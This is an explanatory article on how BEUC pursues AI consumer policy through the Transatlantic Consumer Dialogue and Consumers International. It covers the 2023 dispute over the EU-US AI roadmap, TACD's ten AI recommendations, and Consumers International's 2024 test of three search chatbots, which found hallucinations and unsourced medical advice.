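# BEUC's AI advocacy beyond the EU: the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue and Consumers International

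## Before 2023: How BEUC came to work with American and global consumer groups

BEUC, The European Consumer Organisation, is the umbrella group that represents national consumer organisations before the European Union (EU) institutions. It campaigns on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to influence EU law, but it also addresses the United States government, trade negotiators and other bodies outside the EU. To reach them, it relies on two networks. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) brings European and American groups together to lobby both governments. Consumers International is the worldwide federation of about 200 consumer organisations. BEUC belongs to both, but their demands are not automatically its own.

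### Why a Brussels lobby works abroad

Consumer groups from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded BEUC on 6 March 1962. They did so in response to a call by Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, for consumer organisations to have a say in the common agricultural policy, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union in *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*. As of January 2026, BEUC had 42 members in 31 countries, according to its *Our members*, including non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It has more than 50 staff in Brussels, according to its *Who we are*, and is funded by its members and an EU grant.

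BEUC's *International affairs* argues for working abroad on the grounds that EU consumer policy has a clear legislative process, but the EU's dealings with other countries can affect it from outside. BEUC worries mainly about trade talks. If the EU promises a trading partner not to require something of companies, a later EU law that requires it will conflict with that promise. BEUC therefore follows bilateral trade negotiations and the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. It does not object to regulators in different countries talking to each other, as long as the talks are voluntary and serve to improve EU decisions, tackle common problems or prepare joint action.

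The other reason is that the products cross borders. In its *Recommendations for the EU-U.S. cooperation agenda*, TACD (2021) recalled the case of "My Friend Cayla", an internet-connected doll. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that a stranger could use the doll to talk to a child from a distance, and in 2016 groups on both sides of the Atlantic took action against toys of this kind. An AI service that a company runs from the United States and sells in Europe presents the same difficulty, because the company is outside the jurisdiction where the harm occurs.

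### The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue

TACD grew partly out of a pledge by the EU and the United States to involve civil society more in transatlantic policy. They made this pledge for the first time in the New Transatlantic Agenda of 1995 and an economic partnership of 1998, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue*. The pledge led to several dialogues, and the consumer one started in September 1998, at the end of a Washington meeting that more than 60 consumer representatives attended.

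Official backing gave TACD access to the authorities. The European Commission describes annual meetings, held alternately in the United States and Europe, at which TACD discusses its positions with them. In April 2010 the US Commerce Department hosted one session, on how an anti-counterfeiting trade agreement would affect consumers. Rogers (2010), who hosted the session, reported on it in *The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) Gathers at Commerce to Discuss the Impact*. From 2013 a main concern of the network was the negotiations for the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a broad EU-US trade agreement that never came about.

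TACD membership is open to European and American consumer organisations that work nationally or internationally and are independent of business and political interests. Member counts range from 75 to 78, depending on the year and the document. *Transatlantic Public Policy Advocacy Through the TACD*, an older description by the lobbyists' association AALEP, lists 50 European and 27 American members. BEUC and national consumer groups such as Germany's vzbv and Belgium's Test Achats are listed as separate members. The American members include general consumer groups and digital rights organisations.

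Members work in five policy committees, which TACD lists as food, intellectual property, digital, trade and financial services. A steering committee and the committee chairs set the direction. The committees usually produce resolutions, which are joint policy documents addressed to the EU and US authorities and have no legal force. Members adopt these by consensus. According to AALEP, observer organisations from elsewhere may contribute views but may not block a consensus decision, which implies that full members can. TACD (2004) likewise told the US government that it had developed "consensus policy positions". A consensus rule tends to favour demands that no member strongly opposes, and it makes it hard to tell from a resolution which members pushed for which demands.

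The posts show more about who does the work. The table compares the line-up in TACD's *Activity Report 2023-2024* with the 2026 line-up, after the steering committee election TACD announced that February. TACD's *Who's who* is the source for the later committee posts.

| Organisation | 2023–2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BEUC | Agustín Reyna on the steering committee; Léa Auffret EU co-chair of the trade committee | Reyna on the steering committee; Auffret director of the secretariat |
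| Consumer Federation of America | Susan Weinstock US co-chair of TACD | Weinstock US co-chair of TACD |
| Norwegian Consumer Council | Finn Myrstad EU co-chair of the digital committee | Myrstad EU co-chair of TACD; Linn Høgåsen EU co-chair of the digital committee |
| EPIC (Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group) | Calli Schroeder US co-chair of the digital committee | Schroeder on the steering committee; Maria Villegas Bravo US co-chair of the digital committee |
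| Public Citizen (a US advocacy group) | Robert Weissman on the steering committee; Melanie Foley US co-chair of the trade committee | Weissman and Foley in the same posts |

Isabelle Buscke of vzbv was the European co-chair of the whole network in 2023–2024. BEUC held neither of the top two seats in either period. The digital committee, which most AI issues fall under, had Norwegian and American chairs in both periods. However, a BEUC officer, Maryant Fernandez, once served as interim EU co-chair of that committee's predecessor, the information society committee, according to CERRE's *Maryant Fernandez*. Within TACD, BEUC is strongest in trade policy and in the secretariat.

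### How the secretariat came to BEUC

Consumers International ran TACD from its London office for two decades. Its *European Commission* describes the federation as TACD's "permanent Secretariat", with Commission support since 1999. The federation's *Report of the Trustees for the Year Ended 31 December 2019* shows the arrangement still in place and names the Commission as the funder.

Consumers International's *Report of the Trustees for the Year Ended 31 December 2020* says that the Commission-funded TACD project ended that year and that Consumers International had transferred the hosting of the network to BEUC. Some outdated official pages, including the Commission's, still name Consumers International as the secretariat.

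The trustees did not give any further reason for the move or explain why BEUC became the new host. Their accounts show that Consumers International expected to lose £500,000 in income because of the pandemic, restructured, and went from an average of 30 staff in 2019 to 19 in 2020. It probably had little reason to keep supporting a network whose grant had run out.

Replacement funding for TACD was already on its way. The Ford Foundation's *The European Consumer Organization* records a $100,000 grant to BEUC, approved in July 2020 and starting that September, to coordinate TACD's digital policy committee. A second Ford grant for the committee, of $150,000, followed in April 2022, and the foundation doubled it in June 2024. TACD names Ford and Luminate, another philanthropy, as its current funders. The network, which used to rely on money from one of the governments it lobbies, now relies on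 private foundations, and Ford pays its share through BEUC.

Anna Fielder led the secretariat for about twenty years and remained director through the move. Léa Auffret succeeded her on 1 September 2025 and stayed on part time as BEUC's head of international affairs, as TACD announced in *Léa Auffret to become Director of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue Secretariat*. TACD and BEUC share a street address and a telephone number in Brussels. These ties don't give BEUC the right to decide what TACD says, but a BEUC manager runs the network day to day, and any account of their joint work has to allow for that.

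### Consumers International

Five consumer organisations from the United States, Western Europe and Australia founded Consumers International in 1960. It now has over 200 members in more than 100 countries and represents consumers in bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also coordinates World Consumer Rights Day, which is held every 15 March and had AI as its theme in 2024.

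BEUC calls itself an "associate member" of Consumers International, but the federation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists only full, affiliate, government and supporter members. The federation's entry for BEUC, *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*, gives the year 1965 without explanation and doesn't name a membership class. "Associate" may be an older name for what is now affiliate membership, but neither body confirms this.

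Only full members of Consumers International send voting delegates to its General Assembly, which elects the president and the council. The federation had 94 full members at the end of 2020, fewer than half of its total membership. If BEUC is not one of them, it has no vote, and European influence on the federation would come through national groups such as Test Achats and the Danish Consumer Council, which had their own seats on the 2019–2023 board.

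Consumers International explicitly takes precedence over BEUC at the Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards. Under terms published by the FAO, the UN's food agency, BEUC may take part as an observer only when Consumers International is absent; otherwise it must join the federation's delegation. These terms don't cover AI, but they are consistent with a division of labour in which BEUC speaks for Europeans in Brussels and the federation speaks globally.

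Consumers International was working on AI well before 2023. In 2019 it studied how consumers in Australia, India and Japan understood the AI in the services they used, and found enthusiasm and a range of concerns. The next year it joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, and a fellow funded by the Mozilla Foundation published a report on AI in advertising under Consumers International's name. The federation's annual reports mention no role for BEUC in any of this.

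### Different tools on each side of the Atlantic

The groups in TACD have similar aims but work in different legal systems. European organisations put much of their effort into general laws that bind a whole market, and BEUC exists largely for that purpose. Their national members test products and take the findings to the authorities as evidence. In 2020, European groups ordered 250 items from online marketplaces, choosing ones they suspected might be risky, and found that 66% failed EU safety law. Because the sample was not random, the figure is more useful as evidence for a complaint to a regulator than as an estimate for the whole market.

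American groups have fewer general statutes to work with, so they turn to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, and to Congress and the states. When the FTC was considering new privacy rules, TACD and partner organisations urged it to act against commercial surveillance, the tracking of people's behaviour for profit. Consumer Federation of America (2019) reported paying for 82 state and local activists to travel to its second annual Consumer Lobby Day and giving small grants to 15 state and local groups. American groups also still seek legislation, often modelled on Europe's. In *Strengthening the Consumer Voice Across the Atlantic*, Sally Greenberg, head of the National Consumers League, another US member, pointed to EU protections for airline passengers that Americans still lack.

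TACD is useful in practice because it moves material between the two systems. A European investigation can become the basis of an FTC complaint. TACD says its members' research and their 2021 complaint about Amazon's online practices led the FTC to investigate, though this is its own account. Less material moves in the other direction, and most of it is explanatory. In June 2024, for example, European groups briefed more than 40 congressional staff on EU digital and competition law.

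### The 2021 recommendations

In 2021 the EU and the US government set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum with working groups on subjects such as technology standards, data governance and online platforms. TACD welcomed the talks because they were voluntary, and published its recommendations for them on 6 December 2021. The next day, BEUC's *EU-US cooperation should make consumer markets fairer and safer* (2021) called the voluntary approach a "profound shift" from TTIP, in which the two sides had sought mandatory convergence of their rules.

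TACD insisted that the two governments use the forum to exchange information and good practice, not to influence each other's legislation or deter each other from stronger protection. This condition would shape its later position on AI. As an example of such pressure, it cited Washington threatening tariffs over the EU's new laws on digital services and markets. Its four main demands were openness to public interest groups, affordable medicines, a green transition that protects consumers, and a digital environment that respects rights.

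AI came under the fourth. TACD warned of discrimination by algorithms and of decisions made inside a "black box" that consumers can neither understand nor control. It cited a survey by EU consumer organisations in which most respondents thought companies were using AI to manipulate consumer decisions, though many also found the technology useful. Its requests to the TTC were mostly mild, asking the governments to compare methods for assessing and auditing the risks of AI systems and to share case studies of how real applications affect consumers.

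Two of the requests went further. TACD wanted the working group on global trade challenges to explore how regulators, consumer advocates and researchers could get access to algorithms and source code, so that they could detect discrimination and other illegal conduct. Governments negotiate limits on forced technology transfer to stop other states from requiring companies to hand over secrets in exchange for market access. TACD objected that such limits, if drawn too widely, could also prevent an authority from inspecting an AI system to check whether it complies with domestic law.

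In its other request, TACD insisted that legislation should set the legal principles and that technical standards should cover only technical implementation. The reasoning was as much democratic as technical, since a standards committee should not decide what counts as a fundamental right. TACD also asked for help so that consumer organisations could take part in writing the standards.

The paper proposed an enforcement agreement between the FTC and the EU's network of national consumer authorities. The two sides would share information and could investigate on each other's behalf when a company in one jurisdiction harmed consumers in the other. TACD made this proposal for online marketplaces, not AI, although the cross-border problem is the same. Separately, BEUC had written to the Commission in November 2021 to ask who was overseeing these dialogues, since several covered the same ground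 and might reach different conclusions.

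## 2023: The dispute over the EU-US roadmap and the joint demands on AI

In December 2022 the EU and the US government published a plan for joint work on AI through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). BEUC and TACD had wanted the TTC to leave each side's legislation alone, and they feared that the plan would interfere with it.

The Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) proposed that officials and experts agree on the meaning of terms such as "risk", "harm" and "bias". They would also cooperate on international technical standards, build a public collection of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy, and track AI risks and incidents. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, valued the TTC as a place to coordinate but thought that being non-binding limited its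 impact.

BEUC and TACD responded on 13 February with a joint paper, *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on artificial intelligence* (2023). Three days later, before a public event on the roadmap, they repeated their main objections in a press release, *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU's artificial intelligence regulation* (2023). In it, Monique Goyens, then head of BEUC and a co-chair of TACD, complained that the roadmap "goes too far in trying to define key artificial intelligence concepts".

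### The objections to the roadmap

The main objection was that trade officials would define words that have legal consequences. "Safety" and "risk" already have legal meanings in EU product safety and chemicals law, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides how to interpret them. The member states' national laws determine the meaning of "harm". The meaning of "bias" was still undecided, because the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act at the time and might leave the details to technical standards.

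BEUC and TACD warned that a narrow transatlantic definition of bias might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. This would most likely happen through standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the legal duties they cover. The TTC's glossary has no legal force, but it could still weaken the law if those standards adopted a narrow definition from it, because a company might then never test for the discrimination that the definition left out.

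The roadmap also proposed joint tests of AI systems without settling who should carry them out. BEUC and TACD saw a conflict of interest in companies assessing their own products, since those companies want to sell them as quickly as possible. They asked for third-party assessment of high-risk systems as a minimum. This request is in some tension with their main objection, that legislators on each side should make their own choices, because it asked the TTC to favour one answer to a question on which, according to the roadmap, the two sides differed.

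The two groups argued that industry holds too many seats in the bodies that write standards, and that countries without democratic values play a large part in the international ones. They repeated TACD's 2021 position that standards should settle only technical matters, not, for instance, what counts as discrimination. They also complained that officials had not consulted most consumer groups while drafting the roadmap. They wanted the mandates of the TTC's new expert groups to be published and, if outsiders took part, business, civil society and academia to be equally represented.

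Their last major objection concerned world trade law. The roadmap endorsed the principles of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires governments to avoid "unnecessary obstacles to trade". BEUC and TACD argued that governments have often struggled to show that a measure is necessary, and would struggle more with a technology as new as AI. Their evidence was fairly thin. They cited a study by Public Citizen, itself a TACD member, about the general exceptions in WTO law, which are separate from the agreement on technical barriers. That agreement already bound both the EU and the United States, so the roadmap added political emphasis but no new obligation.

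BEUC and TACD supported some parts of the plan. They liked the idea of tracking risks because authorities could use the results to classify a technology as high-risk or, in extreme cases, take it off the market. They also supported the public collection of measurement methods, as long as it favoured peer-reviewed work over metrics that AI companies had written for themselves.

### The business case for common approaches

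Business groups wanted more convergence. In their *US Chamber Business Europe Joint Statement TTC4* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the employers' federation BusinessEurope asked the EU and US to harmonise their AI laws as far as possible. They argued that democracies should set AI standards together or risk leaving the job to countries with other values. They also complained about the cost of repeatedly proving that a product complies with each side's rules, citing machinery and medical devices. A company that must document one AI system for two regulators has the same problem. The groups did not estimate the possible savings.

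The roadmap was more modest than this. Omaar, in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, pointed out that the governments were trying to make their policies interoperable rather than write the same rules. If an American and a European regulator mean the same thing by "robustness", each can understand the other's test results and still set a different pass mark. This reasonably answers part of the BEUC-TACD paper. However, the business statement shows that influential groups did hope for common rules, so the worry about where a shared vocabulary might lead had some basis.

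### What became of the roadmap

Speakers from the European Commission and the US standards institute NIST soon gave some reassurance at a stakeholder event on the roadmap. They said that both sides would keep full autonomy and that the TTC would not produce standards, according to the Trade and Technology Dialogue's summary, *TTC Working Group 1* (2023).

The Trade and Technology Council's first joint glossary, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 31 May 2023 with 65 terms. The experts listed another 41 as pending, including "risk", "harm" and "artificial intelligence", to avoid interfering with legislation under way. This met a large part of the BEUC-TACD objection, although the experts did not say whose comments, if anyone's, had persuaded them. They still defined "bias", "discrimination" and "safety", against the two groups' advice.

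In April 2024 the Trade and Technology Council published a second edition of the glossary, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones, after a public call that drew 34 contributions. It still did not define "risk" or "harm". Its definition of "deep fake" came directly from the AI Act, which the European Parliament had by then approved. This was the order BEUC and TACD wanted, with legislators defining a term before the glossary adopted it.

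The new entry for "discrimination" shows why the groups had worried. It describes differential treatment based on factors "such as their ethnicity, culture or religion". It omits sex, age and disability, which EU law protects, though "such as" leaves room for them. At least one official body also used the glossary. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, cited the first edition in its *Glossary of Terms* for the meaning of "accountability".

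Meanwhile the TTC had moved on to chatbots. Camille Ford (2023), in *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report*, recorded that Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies at the event on 31 May 2023, to fill the gap until laws were ready. The outside speakers on AI included the heads of Anthropic and Aleph Alpha and the president of Microsoft. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called for rigorous audits and a larger role for civil society, but no consumer association was on the panel.

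The TTC held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven on 4 and 5 April 2024. It was the last before the EU and US elections, according to AmCham EU's *The Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting* (2024). No seventh meeting appears to have followed.

### The resolution of May 2023

The February paper was mostly about what the two governments should not do together. On 23 May 2023 TACD set out what each of them should do at home, in a resolution numbered DIGI 01/23. TACD's *Policy priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has ten recommendations:

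1. Mandatory rules on transparency, accountability and fairness for everyone responsible for an AI system, covering both the algorithms and the data.
2. A definition of AI that is wide enough to protect consumers but does not take in almost all software.
3. A ban or an indefinite moratorium on certain uses.
4. An independent audit of high-risk systems, before they go on sale or into continued use.
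5. A part for civil society in designing AI standards.
6. A right to object to an AI decision with a significant impact and to have a person review it.
7. Human oversight of all high-risk systems.
8. Privacy by design, which includes not training systems on indiscriminately scraped data.
9. Security by design, which includes protecting training data against deliberate corruption.
10. A right to complain and a right to collective redress.

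TACD's third recommendation was to stop seven uses of AI. Five are emotion recognition, facial analysis in publicly accessible spaces, social scoring by public or private bodies, predictive policing, and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical features. The other two are AI that distorts people's behaviour without their awareness and AI that exploits their vulnerabilities, where either causes or is likely to cause harm. As an example of exploiting vulnerabilities, TACD described social media recommending self-harm content to depressed teenagers, which contributed to the death of a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom.

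Generative AI is not among the seven. TACD asked regulators to act against services that break existing law and asked legislators to fill the gaps in that law. But the eighth recommendation, taken literally, would have come close to banning the leading chatbots of the time, because their makers had trained them on huge amounts of text scraped from the internet. TACD did not say how it would reconcile the two positions.

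Some of TACD's examples of harm are stronger than others. The Dutch government used an automated system that wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and some of them went bankrupt or had to move house. TACD also cited an Airbnb patent for judging how trustworthy guests are from their online data and a Spotify patent for suggesting songs based on the emotion in a listener's voice. A patent shows what a company has thought of doing, but not that it sells the product or that anyone has been harmed.

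An annex lists what the auditors' impact assessment should contain. The auditors would have to describe which decisions the system makes or supports, whether it makes the final decision, how it works, what data it takes in and produces, and what it can do beyond its intended use. They would weigh its benefits, citing supporting research, against its costs to consumers. They would also examine its effect on fundamental rights, including those of people who never chose to use it, and refer to yearly checks of its accuracy and bias. TACD wanted these assessments made public.

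### The evidence for two of the bans

For emotion recognition, TACD relied on a 2019 review of the scientific literature by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They concluded that facial movements do not reliably show what someone feels. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so someone who smiles may not be happy and someone who scowls may not be angry. This is good evidence against a system that claims to read a job applicant's feelings from a video.

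The review covers only faces, so it does not settle whether software can detect emotion from a voice, as in the Spotify patent, which TACD also wanted to ban. Barrett and her colleagues also found that people smile when happy, and scowl when angry, more often than chance would predict. TACD left this out when it said there is "no reliable evidence" for inferring emotions from facial movements. A signal too weak for judging one person may still be worth money to an advertiser who wants to be right slightly more often. The case against using it in advertising has to rest on privacy and manipulation, not on inaccuracy.

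On facial analysis in public spaces, TACD cited a 2019 NIST study of algorithms from most of the industry. According to TACD, the software was up to 100 times more likely to return a false match for a non-white person than for a white person. That figure is the maximum, and NIST found large differences between algorithms. NIST tested whether software could match photographs of faces, mostly from official sources such as visa applications and police records. It did not test cameras in a crowd or software that guesses a person's age or mood. The results are also too old to be a good guide to the error rates of systems on sale in 2026.

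TACD also argued that people in a crowd rarely get a chance to consent to being identified. A perfectly accurate system would make this problem worse, because nobody could escape it.

### One refused loan under TACD's demands

TACD named credit scoring as a system that significantly affects people, so a loan application is a fair test of how its demands fit together. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score applicants and rejects a woman's application.

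An independent auditor would have examined the system before the bank could use it. The published assessment would show, for instance, whether the score draws on an applicant's postcode and whether it wrongly rejects some groups more often than others. When the woman applied, the bank would have to tell her that an AI system was involved. After the refusal, it would have to explain to her how the system reached its result. TACD wanted explanations to go to regulators and the public too. In a case like this, those could only be general accounts of the system, since her finances are private.

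She could then object and ask for a person to review the decision. The review would do little for her if the bank employee could only read the score off a screen. The demand for human oversight would therefore require the maker to build the system so that the employee can understand the grounds for a result and override it. If she still thought the refusal was unlawful, she could complain to a public authority and claim compensation, or join other rejected applicants in a collective action. TACD also suggested that regulators consider making companies delete models, as the FTC did in a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children.

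TACD set no deadline for the review and did not say who has to prove that the system discriminated. The line between credit scoring and the social scoring it wanted to ban is also unclear. A score based on missed payments would presumably be legal with these safeguards, but one based on the applicant's social media posts might not be.

### How the demands compare with later law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The United States has no federal counterpart, so older laws on credit, discrimination and unfair business practices apply to AI.

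| TACD's demand | AI Act as adopted | US federal law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk | No general ban |
| Ban facial analysis in public spaces | Ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions | No general ban |
| Ban social scoring | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | No general ban |
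| Independent audit of high-risk systems | Most makers assess their own systems; some biometric systems and regulated products need an outside body | No general duty |
| Explanation of decisions | Right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most high-risk systems | Lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit; no general right |
| Human review on request | Human oversight is compulsory for high-risk systems; the right to a review comes from EU data protection law and covers fully automated decisions | No general right; consumers can dispute errors in their credit reports |
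| Complaints and collective redress | Right to complain to an authority; consumer groups can bring collective actions | Complaints to the FTC; private and class actions under particular laws, including credit laws |

The widest gap between TACD and the EU is over audits. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but lets the makers of these systems assess them themselves. BEUC and TACD had described this conflict of interest in February 2023. Lenders also carry out their own assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. In the US, a law from the 1970s already gives people who are refused a loan a right to the main reasons, but they have no similar general right when an algorithm decides something other than credit.

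Europe's bans came closer to what TACD wanted, but they were usually narrower. Under the Act, for example, predicting that someone will commit a crime is prohibited only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The overlap is weak evidence of TACD's influence, because the European Commission had already proposed bans on harmful manipulation and on social scoring by public authorities in 2021, two years before the resolution.

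### June 2023: the report, the joint action and the letter to Biden

BEUC acted on generative AI without waiting for new law. On 12 April 2023 it wrote to the EU's consumer safety authorities, and on 21 April it asked the consumer protection authorities to open an inquiry. Data protection authorities were already acting, and Italy's had temporarily stopped ChatGPT at the end of March. BEUC wanted authorities to use safety and consumer law in the same way. According to Techzine's *ChatGPT hallucinations*, one of BEUC's concerns was that false but plausible answers could mislead people and expose them to fraud.

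The Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, made the fullest version of the argument in *Ghost in the machine*, published on 20 June 2023. The report surveys known and emerging harms and the laws that might apply to them, but does not test products. The council wrote it between February and May, with contributions from BEUC, Germany's vzbv, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and others. It covers manipulation, errors, bias, privacy and fraud, as well as subjects further from ordinary consumer policy, such as water use and the exploitation of workers.

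The report explains why it is hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. One organisation may assemble the training data, another build the basic model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer it to the public. Midjourney runs its image generator on its own servers and can add filters. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and alter, so it cannot control the copies or what people make with them. A law that put duties only on the original developer would leave out many of the companies involved. The Norwegian Consumer Council therefore wanted strong obligations for both developers and the companies that deploy the systems. It also urged authorities to enforce existing law immediately while legislators worked on new rules.

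Consumer groups took this up with their governments on the same day. BEUC announced in *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) that groups from 14 European countries were asking national authorities to investigate. TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights* counts 16 groups, including the Norwegian Consumer Council, but the council's launch page, *New report* (2023), lists only 15, including TACD. The missing group is probably KEPKA, a Greek group that appears on BEUC's list.

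BEUC is on neither list of participants, but it contributed to the report and publicised the action. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, served as a spokesperson and told authorities not to "wait idly" for harm to happen. The Norwegian council wrote the report, and the national groups approached their own authorities.

For the American part of the action, TACD wrote to President Joe Biden. The two chairs of its digital committee, Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian council and Calli Schroeder of EPIC, signed the letter, and nobody from BEUC did. TACD (2023) asked the administration to enforce existing laws, be cautious about generative AI in the public sector and support new rules. It wanted a complete ban on uses that are "clearly harmful or likely to be clearly harmful", but did not repeat its list of seven. It offered to discuss reports by three of its members, Public Citizen, EPIC and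 the Norwegian council, with Biden's staff. It also returned to the dispute over the roadmap, asking that the TTC not undermine binding standards once they were in place.

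## 2024: World Consumer Rights Day and the global test of chatbots

In March 2024 Consumers International ran a worldwide campaign on AI. BEUC and its Norwegian member had worked on generative AI for much of 2023, but BEUC's visible role in the campaign was small.

World Consumer Rights Day falls on 15 March because President John F. Kennedy sent the US Congress a message on consumer rights on that date in 1962. He was the first world leader to formally address the subject, according to Consumers International's *United Nations Recognition of World Consumer Rights Day*. Consumer groups first observed the day in 1983, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2024). Consumers International, which chooses the theme, chose "Fair and responsible AI for consumers" for 2024, after digital finance in 2022 and clean energy in 2023.

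The federation gave its reasons in *World Consumer Rights Day 2024 to equip consumers for an AI future* (2024). Generative AI was spreading quickly, and the federation expected it to bring misinformation, privacy violations and discrimination. It focused on chatbots that search the web because people use search engines every day, often without noticing, and can't see how the engines choose their results. A chatbot's choices are even harder to see, because it combines several web pages into one answer and the reader may never look at the originals.

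### The week of debates

Consumers International ran four sessions between 12 and 15 March. Its programme, *World Consumer Rights Day 2024* (2024), lists speakers from regulators, companies and consumer groups, but none from BEUC.

The opening session dealt with scams and deepfakes. The panel included Hayley Fletcher of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, Rocio Concha of the British consumer group Which?, and Scott Knapp, who works on buyer protection at Amazon. The panellists agreed that consumers should not have to protect themselves against such sophisticated fraud, according to Consumers International's *Consumer advocates lead a global call for fair and responsible AI*. Robert Weissman, a TACD steering committee member speaking as president of Public Citizen, wanted a legal obligation to tell consumers whenever they are dealing with an AI. Such a rule would help with company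 chatbots, but fraudsters would ignore it.

The second session covered training data, and its speakers included Stephanie Nguyen, chief technology officer of the US Federal Trade Commission. The organisers pointed out that two of the three biggest language models relied on data from a single web crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically. Nicholas Piachaud of the Mozilla Foundation asked companies to stop hiding their data policies in service agreements and to give people an easy way to opt out.

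Members discussed the results of the chatbot exercise behind closed doors on the third day. Rebeca Grynspan, head of the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, also addressed the debate series. In her speech, *Fair and Responsible AI for Consumers*, she called for a new generation of consumer protection rules and a global framework for AI. She also said that only 36% of people in the least developed countries were online and that AI could not be fair to people who had no access to it, a concern less prominent in the European and American papers.

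### How the chatbot exercise worked

*The Consumer Experience of Generative AI* (2024) describes how Consumers International asked its members to try three chatbots before World Consumer Rights Day. All three used retrieval-augmented generation, which means they wrote answers using material fetched from an outside source instead of relying only on what the model learned in training. The federation assumed that such chatbots would eventually replace ordinary search engines.

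The Australian Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), which took part in the test, identified the chatbots as Perplexity, You and Google Bard (since renamed Gemini). According to CPRC, one prompt asked what medicine and dose to give a two-year-old with symptoms of a fever. Another asked why governments should not regulate "buy now, pay later" credit, using only information from Consumers International. The third asked for a summary of a text on dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. These prompts seem to match the official report's three tasks of finding information, making an argument and summarising.

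Participants entered the prompts, read the answers and filled in a survey. They looked for three kinds of problem:

- Hallucination, meaning invented information that the chatbot presents as fact. The federation distinguished factual hallucination, where the answer conflicts with the real world, from faithfulness hallucination, where the answer departs from the prompt or contradicts itself.
- Poor verifiability, meaning that the answer has no citations or that a reader cannot confirm them.
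- Bias towards a region, a company or a gender.

Thirty-five members took part. After checking the quality of the responses, Consumers International kept 33, from 19 countries. Of these participants, 42% came from low- and middle-income countries, and about half considered themselves familiar with generative AI.

### What the participants reported

The table gives the share of participants who reported each kind of hallucination.

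| Task | Factual hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 12% | 34% |
| Making an argument | 33% | 52% |
| Summarising a text | 12% | 27% |

The argument task had the worst results, and the prompt is a likely reason. Testers asked for a consumer federation's case against regulation, which the federation may never have made. According to CPRC, Bard replied that it had no access to the federation's material, then gave reasons of its own. Perplexity said it would cite the federation but cited other sources. The You chatbot replied that the information did not exist and listed pros and cons instead. These are failures to follow an instruction, but they don't show that chatbots go wrong half the time when asked for an argument.

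The sample was also too small for precise rates. Even if the 33 participants had been a random sample, the confidence interval around the 52% would run from about 35% to 68%. They were volunteers from consumer organisations, so the real uncertainty is greater. Consumers International did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so nobody can use the exercise to rank them. The products have also changed too much since early 2024 for the figures to apply to the chatbots of 2026.

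Depending on the prompt, between 46% and 56% of responses included citations, and no response had a citation for everything in it. The share probably varied between chatbots. In the Australian test, Perplexity and You gave some citations, a few of which CPRC could not verify, while Bard gave none. Only one chatbot offered a way to double-check an answer, and participants found that option only a third of the time.

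The medical prompt produced the most worrying answers. Consumers International reported that all three chatbots advised against asking them for medical advice, but many of their answers went on to give it, sometimes in detail and without a source. The strength of the warning varied with the chatbot and the participant's country. At least a quarter of the time, participants thought they saw advertising in or beside the advice. In Australia, Perplexity suggested three brands of medicine, and Bard recommended a US poison helpline. Bard's answer began with a disclaimer, but a parent who called that helpline could still lose time in an emergency.

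Participants often noticed a North American bias, such as American brand names and sources, and the helpline is another example. Testing in many countries was useful here because an American tester would probably not have noticed that the number was foreign.

Some 94% of participants found the chatbots intuitive and 64% would use them again. However, 88% were worried about the effect of generative AI on consumer rights, 85% said they would always check the answers, and only 39% felt comfortable with other consumers using the chatbot they had tested. The federation took this as a sign that consumers are generally aware of the risks. But the participants work for consumer organisations, and their job includes looking out for threats to consumer rights, so the 88% figure is better evidence of opinion within the movement than among the public.

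Consumers International acknowledged most of these limits. It wrote that the exercise was neither representative nor a controlled trial, that its criteria were incomplete, and that participants judged the answers subjectively despite having a guide with common definitions. It also warned that problems could exist even where participants found none. Participants reported only the hallucinations they spotted, and the errors tended to be subtle, so they may well have missed some.

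The caveats were missing when Helena Leurent, the federation's director general, presented the results at a UN conference in Geneva in July 2025. *Safeguarding and empowering consumers in the age of AI* (2025), her slide deck, states that "100%" of the chatbots hallucinated, without mentioning that only three were tested. She did describe the experiment as "capacity building and learning", which fairly describes what it could achieve.

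### The vision paper and TACD's demands

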